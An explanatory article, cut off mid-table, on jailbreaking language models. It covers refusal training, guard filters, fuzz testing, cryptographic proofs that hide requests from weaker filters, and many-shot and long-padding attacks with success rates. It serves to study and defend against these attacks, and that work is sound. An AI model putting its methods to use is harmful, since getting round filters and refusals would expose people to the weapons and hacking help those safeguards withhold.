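# Long-context and obfuscated jailbreaks of language models, and fuzz testing as a defence

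## How language models refuse, how filters screen prompts, and what fuzz testing is

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what is likely to come next in a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks depend on length and surround the request with many thousands of words. Others depend on obfuscation, which changes an instruction's encoding, spelling, language or framing but keeps its meaning recoverable.

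Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, comes from software engineering. A tool generates or alters many inputs, feeds them to a program and records which ones make it fail. In recent years, security researchers have used these tools on language models to try to find jailbreaks before attackers do.

### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word, a misspelling or an encoded string breaks into several. A spelling change that a reader would barely notice can therefore give the model a quite different sequence of tokens. To answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

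The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents and the answer in progress. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The standard version of GPT-4, released in 2023, had 8,192 tokens. In early 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, nearly 500 times the size of GPT-3's. Developers wanted larger windows so that users could load whole books or codebases, but attackers can use the extra space too.

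### How a model learns to refuse

A base model has been trained only to continue text, using a large body of general writing, which gives it little tendency to refuse requests. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about culture, some of them sensitive, and found that base models hardly ever refused. Refusals appeared with later training, but the answers models did give to sensitive questions became more accurate, with the average score rising from about 0.48 for base models to 0.66 for models trained to follow instructions. The study concludes that this training suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. Because the study tested cultural knowledge, the result applies to dangerous material such as weapons designs only by analogy, but it is consistent with successful jailbreaks, which show that the model could already produce the content.

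Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers pair such requests with example refusals and adjust the model until it is likely to refuse. They can also use reinforcement learning, which involves rating the model's own answers and rewarding the good ones. OpenAI trains its recent models to reason at length before they answer, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this reasoning helps the models apply the company's policies and resist attempts to get round them.

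Safety training can change a model surprisingly little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measured how far safety training had moved the predictions of Llama and Gemma models at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero where two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. Most of the divergence was in the first few tokens of the answer. Such a small change can make a model look safe because text that opens with "I cannot" seldom goes on to give the help requested. The base model has already learned that pattern from ordinary writing, so training only has to make the opening likely. If something in the prompt steers the answer away from such an opening, the training has much less influence on what follows.

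Those were 2024 models, and later work has continued to find refusal concentrated in small parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several such results. One group traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another), another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons, and a third got past the safeguards through a single neuron. These experiments need access to a model's internals, which the developers of the leading commercial systems do not publish, so it is unclear how far the findings hold for those systems.

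Training can also cause false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request, often because its wording resembles that of a harmful one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusals used in training into the statement that declines and the reasons that follow it. It found that the declining statement contributed significantly to false refusals, and that stock opening phrases made models more sensitive to superficial cues even when the phrases contained no explicit refusal. These errors occur because the model has learned a statistical association between certain kinds of text and refusal, rather than a fixed rule about harmful content. For the same reason, it can fail to refuse a harmful request in unfamiliar wording.

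Developers therefore report refusal as a rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve of these requests. The tests use prompts built to defeat a model, so neither rate describes everyday use.

### The layers of a deployed system

Refusals sometimes fail, so developers do not rely on them alone. OpenAI lists three kinds of protection against cyber misuse: trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection of abusive users, with action taken against them. The classifiers, called guard models, are separate and usually smaller models that label prompts or answers as allowed or blocked. An input filter checks the prompt before the main model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer.

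Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the anthrax vaccine works. The application adds the question to the developer's standing instructions and converts the combined text into tokens. The input filter scores how likely the text is to seek prohibited help. The word "anthrax" may raise the score slightly, but a well-trained filter also weighs the rest of the sentence, so the score stays below the threshold for blocking the request. The main model's safety training could still lead it to refuse, but it has no good reason to here, so it writes an explanation. The output filter scores the answer piece by piece as it appears and can stop it midway. Finally, the exchange may enter a log that the developer's monitoring systems search for patterns of abuse that a single question wouldn't reveal, such as one account rewording a refused question two hundred times. For accounts it considers riskier, OpenAI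 makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and monitors more context.

A lower threshold stops more attacks but annoys more students. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version of the company's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, refused 0.38% of production traffic, about one exchange in 260, and added 23% to computing costs. Its output filter examined answers without their prompts, so an answer could pass as harmless if the model had swapped sensitive terms for innocent ones.

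The researchers closed part of this gap with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. They then paid people to attack both designs, a practice known as red-teaming, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate per query fell by about half, but the exact ratio is unreliable because only two vulnerabilities were found in the new design.

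Since the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passed on only the suspicious traffic, about a tenth of the total. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computed while writing its answer. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that consistently drew detailed answers to all the test questions. However, expert testers outside the paid programme did find some for the intermediate version, with much effort and the help of automated tools.

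### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who is attacking whom, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get forbidden content from the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The victim is typically the user. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains instructions to send out private files.

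The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. OpenAI calls the hidden-instruction case "indirect" prompt injection and also describes a "direct" kind, in which users try to override the instructions of the company or of the developer who built the application. Limiting the term to instructions hidden in material the model processes keeps it distinct from jailbreaks. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in what a model has learned to refuse, whereas prompt injections work because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. According to Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre has argued that prompt injection may therefore have no definitive fix. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against both kinds of attack.

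Still, the same obfuscation can serve either purpose, and a fuzzer can search for both.

### Where fuzzing comes from

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So of the University of Wisconsin trace fuzz testing to a stormy night when one of them dialled in to his workstation from home. Rain on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands. He had expected this noise, but the group was surprised that it crashed standard programs.

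Miller and colleagues turned the accident into an experiment using a program called fuzz, which generated strings of random characters. Scripts fed these strings to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of the Unix operating system. On the versions they tested fully, between a quarter and a third of the utilities failed. Their definition of failure was deliberately crude. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding, and passed if it ended normally, even if its output was wrong. They offered the technique as a low-effort complement to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct.

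Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, describe the first reviews of fuzz testing as "outright hostile and insulting". When they repeated the test about thirty years later, it still caused failures in 12% of the utilities they tried on Linux, 16% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

Most programs reject random characters immediately, so such input never reaches faults deeper in the code. Michał Zalewski's fuzzer AFL, which appeared in 2013, addressed this by tracking what the program does with each input. *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski's documentation for the tool, describes how AFL adds small markers to the target program to record which parts of the code run and in what order. AFL takes an input file from a queue, trims it, and alters it repeatedly. Whenever an altered file makes the program take a step between two parts of the code that no earlier file had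 triggered, AFL adds that file to the queue and later alters it in turn. This lets AFL gradually reach deeper code without being told what the program does. Engineers call the share of a program's code that a set of tests has run its code coverage, and they call tools like AFL coverage-guided fuzzers.

Old or new, a fuzzer has four parts:

- seeds, the inputs from which it starts;
- mutation, the automatic changes that turn a seed into a new test input;
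- execution, the running of the target on that input;
- a test for failure, which decides whether the result counts as a find.

### What changes when the target is a language model

Seeds and execution carry over easily from software fuzzing to language models. Mutation needs some care, since scrambling a sentence at random tends to destroy its meaning. The harder problems are deciding what counts as a failure and replacing the guidance that code coverage provides in software fuzzing.

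When a jailbreak succeeds, the model returns fluent text, as it does for any other prompt, instead of crashing. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, has to decide whether the answer is harmful and so counts as a successful jailbreak. Software testers call this judge an oracle, and *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term. Conventional fuzzing has a milder form of this problem when it looks for wrong results as well as crashes. Zalewski suggests giving the same input to two libraries that should agree and forcing a crash when their results differ. Nobody has an equally simple check for harm. Judges miss some successful jailbreaks and count some failed ones as successes.

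Unit 42 and Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also defined success differently. Unit 42 asked models for weapons information and counted an evasion as successful if the reply contained any of the ingredients. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each question, and counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer did. A vague but forbidden reply could therefore meet Unit 42's standard without meeting Anthropic's.

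The loss of code coverage is just as much of a problem. An ordinary program runs different branches of its code for different inputs, but a language model performs essentially the same arithmetic on every token, whatever the text means. A refusal and a dangerous answer therefore execute much the same code. Testers of commercial models also can't see the weights or internal scores, so they run black-box tests, which use only the model's answers. Yu and colleagues rely on the judge's verdicts instead of coverage, and keep the prompts that worked as seeds for further mutation.

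Testers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases that end in a successful jailbreak. The rate depends on what they count as a test case. If a tester writes 100 variants of each of ten forbidden questions and exactly one variant of each question gets through, the ASR is 1% when each variant counts as a test case and 100% when each question does.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A query budget is the number of prompts a tester may send to the target model. If each prompt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and a budget of 100 prompts, that is about 63%. The formula is a rough guide because real attempts are not independent, and variants of one prompt tend to fail together. But it explains why Unit 42 regards small failure rates as a practical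 danger once attackers automate their work.

OpenAI's figures show how much a result can depend on the counting rule and the choice of attacks. In the company's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average. On a set of 1,810 attacks selected by the testing firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI always applies the strict rule, under which the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts.

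### In what sense fuzzing is a defence

A fuzzer produces a list of prompts that got through a model's defences, but unlike an input filter, it doesn't block them. The list helps defend the model only if someone uses it to fix the model or its filters before an attacker finds the same prompts. Attackers can run fuzzers too, and Yu and colleagues released theirs as open source.

Software testers have long found bugs faster than maintainers fix them. Some of the bugs that Miller and colleagues found when they later reran their tests had been in the code for years, although the tool that exposes them is free and easy to use. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open-source software continuously, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge that every report adds work for the volunteers and companies who maintain the software,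 because nobody is safer until the maintainers write a fix. Google has therefore begun attaching automatically generated patches to some reports. It tests each patch to confirm that the program compiles, the crash is gone and nothing else has broken.

Repairing a language model is less exact than repairing ordinary software, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. A developer can train the model or a guard on the inputs that defeated it, which is called adversarial training, or adjust a filter's threshold. Either change affects how the system tends to respond to many prompts at once. Such a repair can work on a particular prompt. Yu and colleagues show a jailbreak that succeeded against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and failed against the next. But success on one prompt is little evidence that the repair will stop similar prompts, and later training may undo it. For this reason,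 OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against its new models, and Unit 42 recommends repeating the fuzzing whenever a model, a standing instruction or a filter changes.

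## Proofs that filters must miss some harmful prompts

Testing can reveal harmful prompts that a filter misses, but it can't show that the filter catches all the others. Two recent papers claim to prove that filters will always miss some. One uses cryptography to prove a precise result about filters much weaker than the model they protect. The other draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to make a broader claim, which its proof doesn't support.

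### What the cryptographic theorem covers

Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that no input filter that runs significantly faster than the model behind it can tell all adversarial prompts from innocent ones. The proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

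In these proofs, a program that generates varied, innocent prompts represents ordinary users. While training the filter, its designers may send the model test prompts and study the answers, but once in use, the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also let nearly all the innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

For any such source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a second generator, which produces adversarial prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers to them. A sufficiently fast filter can do little better than guess which of the two generators a prompt came from.

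### Time-lock puzzles

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". The sender can quickly lock a message in a puzzle that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing.

To make a puzzle, the sender multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is what remains after squaring *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder on division by *n* at each step:

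*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Each squaring starts from the result of the last, so someone who has only *r* and *n* must do all *t* squarings in order, and extra processors don't help. The sender, who knows *p* and *q*, can divide 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and use the remainder as a much smaller exponent that gives the same answer.

A toy version uses *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so *n* is 77. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. 77 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a reasonably fast way to factor the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

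Decades of work have produced no other shortcut for the squarings, so cryptographers believe none exists, but they have not proved it. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every kind.

### How the hidden request passes the filter

The argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
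2. The attacker converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. The attacker runs the innocent-prompt generator, but lets this string make the choices that would normally be left to chance. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
4. The filter checks the prompt. To notice anything wrong, it would have to distinguish the string from truly random bits, and it can't do that without far more computation than it has.
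5. The model works back from the wording to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If the decryption doesn't produce a harmful request, the model answers the visible prompt as usual.

The third step works because a language model picks each token partly by chance. Suppose the generator gives one token a probability of three quarters and another one quarter. Two random bits can decide between them, but three of the four possible pairs select the more likely token, so that token alone doesn't reveal which pair the generator used. Ball and colleagues carry the leftover randomness into the choice of the next token. By the end of the prompt, the model can recover the whole string.

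Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a slightly different attack, in which the user enters the puzzle as the random seed that some models accept alongside a prompt. The paper's construction puts the puzzle in the wording of the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to set a seed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the puzzle takes a billion squarings, the model can perform two billion steps per token and the filter can perform 30,000. Using the shortcut, the attacker can create the puzzle with only a few thousand multiplications. The model has more than enough steps to solve it, but the filter runs out after 0.003% of the squarings. A thousand copies of the filter running in parallel would get no further.

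The theorem applies only when the filter has far less running time than the model. It covers filters whose running time stays well below *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, the limit for a billion-step puzzle would be about 31,600 steps. A filter with a tenth of the model's budget, or 200 million steps, would fall outside the theorem, even though it couldn't finish the puzzle by squaring.

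### How far the proof reaches

The proof uses an unusual model, which Ball and colleagues build by wrapping an ordinary model in a program that looks for puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. In *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald warn against reading the theorem as evidence that any given deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. The theorem rules out fast external filters as a general defence, because none can protect every possible model. Quanta Magazine goes further, concluding that there will always be a way past any defence developers build.

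Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. They also argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model, so a single model on which the filter fails is enough to rule it out. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to a model's weights, which the revised paper recommends. It matters less to a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think it contains a hidden puzzle-solver.

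The theorem also gives no estimate of how common such prompts are in practice. Even in the special model, an innocent prompt almost never triggers the hidden behaviour by accident. The proof assumes that harmful requests are a tiny share of all possible messages, so a string decoded from an ordinary prompt will very rarely match one. Fuzzing would therefore struggle to find the flaw, because a fuzzer that mutated ordinary questions would get normal answers nearly every time, and those answers wouldn't help it choose the next mutation.

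The main theorem does not cover filters as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues prove other versions that cover any filter with a practical running time, but these require the model to help the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing its own encryption key. Marinov and Fitzgerald consider it an open question whether an equally strong filter could work when the model gives no such help. They add that such a filter would be odd to build, because developers could use it in place of the model if they trusted it, and would otherwise have to make it safe first.

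Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability, but their theorem doesn't show that every model needs that much or that it would be enough. The theorem also requires a widening gap between the filter and the model it protects. Real guard models are smaller than the models they protect, but a tenfold difference in size doesn't establish that the gap is widening. Some developers have also stopped relying on purely external filters. The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues added to Anthropic's system uses numbers from inside the main model, and the theorem doesn't cover filters with such access.

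The general idea still describes a real weakness, because a model can often decode text that a filter that uses less compute can't. In small tests by Ball and colleagues, encoding usually helped jailbreaks get past two guard models. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues exploited this difference in an attack on commercial models, using simple ciphers instead of time-lock puzzles.

### Output filters

The special model gives its harmful answer in plain text, so an output filter could still catch it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

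The proof reuses the same trick. The model locks harmful content in a puzzle that the filter would take far too long to solve, then hides it in the random choices behind an innocent-looking answer. Harm is defined by a measure that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This measure represents what happens once someone acts on the answer, and it can run for as long as solving the puzzle takes.

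This theorem matters only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to spot. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. Most jailbreaks are meant to produce something more obviously harmful, such as weapons instructions that the attacker can read and use. Filters may still miss such outputs, but the theorem doesn't prove that they must.

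Some filters rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, in the hope of destroying any hidden message. These filters also fail if the hidden message can survive the rewriting. The proof uses ideas from watermarking, which embeds a detectable mark in a model's text that is meant to survive later edits. The result therefore applies only to the kinds of edit that the watermark can withstand.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

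Apostol Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that any finite set of guardrails, however powerful, will fail against some prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean filters, safety training, monitoring and other controls. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, if a computer could list the axioms. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million digits with no pattern need a program about as long as the digits. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin showed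 that a formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain threshold, although almost all long strings do.

Vassilev applies this to the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that the policy should also block. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So infinitely many blocked prompts can be printed only by programs longer than *n* bits.

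Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for some prompt. A program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and then print the corresponding prompt. The program would need to contain *n*, but writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. Even with 50,000 bits for the rest of the code, the program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement once *n* is large enough.

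Vassilev's conclusion that adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof.

No jailbreak can get past a filter that accepts a thousand approved, harmless questions and rejects everything else, yet Vassilev's theorem applies to it as much as to any other filter. Ball and colleagues exclude this nearly useless filter by requiring filters to accept innocent prompts, but Vassilev's proof has no such requirement.

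Vassilev also extends the theorem to models with finite context windows. These models have a finite number of possible prompts, so a developer could in principle label every one. The obstacle is then practical rather than logical, and Vassilev acknowledges that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses similar mathematics to argue for a narrower conclusion, that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This limits which prompts can be proved safe. A cautious filter could still block every prompt it couldn't certify, but it would also refuse some harmless requests.

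There seems to be little published criticism of Vassilev's use of Gödel. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. Vassilev's informal argument for the same conclusion is more persuasive than the proof. Guardrails have to infer what a user intends, and ordinary language is ambiguous. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. This ambiguity gives attackers many ways to disguise a request, but only experiments can show how often they succeed.

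### Making exploits cost more than they are worth

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He wants red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and developers to update their guardrails whenever the teams find one. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, he also wants organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. He told NIST that his aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

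In a rough model where each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker spends *c*/*p* on average per success. At one cent per prompt and a success rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 dollars. If better guardrails cut the rate to one in a million, it rises to 10,000 dollars, which would deter a casual attacker but not a government. For comparison, the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's filters sent more than 50,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found.

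According to Vassilev, finding an unknown flaw in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas anyone can attack a language model by writing a prompt. NIST quotes his warning that once attackers discover a weakness in one company's system, others soon exploit it in systems with the same flaw. The first attacker may pay 10,000 dollars for a working prompt, but others can copy it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

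## Experiments on the length of the input

Researchers have tested the effect of prompt length by padding harmful requests with invented dialogues, essays, textbook-style passages and meaningless Latin. Long prompts weaken refusal in many models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the padding, and studies report very different results for the same model.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

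*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack that became practical only when context windows grew. The attacker fills most of a prompt with invented dialogues, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. The attack relies on a developer's programming interface, because ordinary chat applications don't let users insert a made-up conversation history.

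The team tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0, including one with harmful questions in four categories. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful and agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

| Dialogues in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
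|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 per dialogue, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Milder misbehaviour required fewer dialogues. Claude 2.0 answered harmless questions with insults more than half the time after about 8 dialogues, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On yes-or-no questions that probe for psychopathic attitudes, about 128 dialogues were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answer almost every time.

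The attack could work even when the dialogues and the final question covered different subjects, although in most categories the mismatch made it less effective. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 questions about deception, a mix of dialogues from all the other categories worked about as well as dialogues about deception, but dialogues about discrimination alone failed. An attacker who wants dangerous information therefore doesn't need to have some of it already.

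### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the likelihood of a harmful answer rises with the number of dialogues in a regular way:

−E[log *P*] = *C n*^(−*α*) + *K*

*P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* dialogues, and E is an average over many questions. The negative logarithm rises as the probability falls, from 0 when the answer is certain to 8 when the chance is about 1 in 3,000. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how quickly the value falls as the attacker adds dialogues, and *K* is the level below which it never falls. This relationship is called a power law. When *K* is 0, it is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *C* determines the line's height, or intercept, and *α* its slope.

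As an invented example, suppose the harmful answer is a single word, with *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0. With one dialogue the formula gives 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. Each time the attacker quadruples the number of dialogues, the value halves, so the probability rises to about 2% with 4 dialogues, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. A tester who stopped at one or two dialogues would see almost no harmful answers and could easily conclude that the model was safe.

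The probable mechanism is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model that reads a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word on the list. Anil and colleagues measured in-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, and found power laws there too. They also derived power laws from a simplified model of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier instance of a pattern and copy what came after it.

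Two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. If they do, it will be hard to remove the weakness without also damaging a useful ability. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer dialogues to reach a given chance of a harmful answer.

### What training and warnings changed

Both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and reinforcement learning raised *C* but did not reduce *α*. In the invented example, doubling *C* to 16 cuts the probability after one dialogue from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 9 million, but the attacker can get back to 37% by using 256 dialogues instead of 64. A window of a million tokens has room for nearly 3,000 dialogues of the length Anil and colleagues used.

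Changing either of the other two constants would help more. Halving *α* to 0.25 would raise the number of dialogues needed for a 37% chance from 64 to 4,096. Raising *K* to 3 would keep the probability below about 5% however long the prompt became. The team saw no significant change in *K* during training.

They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten dialogues. In the supervised version, the training data paired these prompts with harmless answers. In the reinforcement-learning version, which used a smaller Claude 2.0 model, harmful answers lowered the model's reward. Both versions made short attacks less likely to work, but extra dialogues still raised the chance of a harmful answer at about the same rate as before. The training may be enough to protect a model with a small context window, but an attacker can reduce the number of dialogues needed by combining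 them with another jailbreak.

Changes to the prompt had more varied results. With 205 dialogues and questions about deception, adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. Adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues left the question of how much these warnings would interfere with ordinary use to later work.

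### Whether the content matters

In Anil's experiments, every extra dialogue added both length and harmful content. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* and concluded that length is the primary factor. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, then asked 50 harmful questions, chosen because models had refused them in short prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. The ASR is the share of questions that got a harmful answer, averaged over repeated runs. The main tests covered six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

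Their best evidence comes from varying the number of harmful dialogues while keeping the total length the same. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 88% of questions after 128 long dialogues, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones. Using sixteen times as many dialogues made little difference, which would be surprising if only the number of dialogues mattered.

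The results for different kinds of padding fit the conclusion much less well. The table shows the ASR in percent. Padded inputs were roughly 128,000 tokens long.

| Padding | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Harmful dialogues | 85 | 87 | 0 |
| Harmless dialogues | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Meaningless dialogues | 76 | 10 | 4 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 | 0 |
| Meaningless prose | 95 | 18 | 5 |

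Of the five kinds of padding, meaningless prose worked far better than essays on Llama-3.1-70B and far worse on Qwen2.5-7B, so length alone did not decide the outcome. None of the five worked well on Llama-3.1-8B at this length.

The attack success rate (ASR) didn't rise steadily with length. With harmful dialogues, the ASR for Llama-3.1-70B went from 3% with no dialogues to 49% with two, fell to zero with 16 and reached 85% only with 512. Essays were most effective at about 8,000 tokens, with an ASR of 91%. Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Its ASR with essays peaked at 49% and was below 1% at the longest length tested.

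All the prompts in this comparison opened with an instruction telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied. That instruction is itself a jailbreak attempt, so the results show how padding affects an existing attack, not whether harmless text alone can jailbreak a model. Kim and colleagues also tested harmful dialogues after a harmless instruction. At full length, the ASR was 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Llama-3.1-70B, but 22% or less for the other four models.

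At shorter lengths, harmless padding sometimes worked better than harmful padding. On Llama-3.1-70B, sixteen harmless dialogues gave an ASR of 57%, while sixteen harmful ones gave 0%. One possible reason is that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which may have taught the models to react to harmful examples in particular. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful dialogues had more effect than harmless ones before instruction tuning and less effect afterwards.

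The study also suggests that the power law is an unreliable way to predict successful attacks. As Kim and colleagues added dialogues to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability fell steadily, much as Anil's formula predicts, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. A particular harmful answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be much less likely than a refusal.

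### Harmless text without a jailbreak instruction

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and had a small model write long, harmless passages on the subject of each request. The passages were not allowed to contain the answer. The attack used neither harmful examples nor an instruction to ignore the rules. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses that a trained classifier judged to have carried out the harmful request, so a vague reply didn't count even if it wasn't a refusal.

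The table compares ASRs, in percent, for the request alone, the same request in a long harmless text, and many-shot jailbreaking as Shah and colleagues implemented it.

| Model | Request alone | Long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
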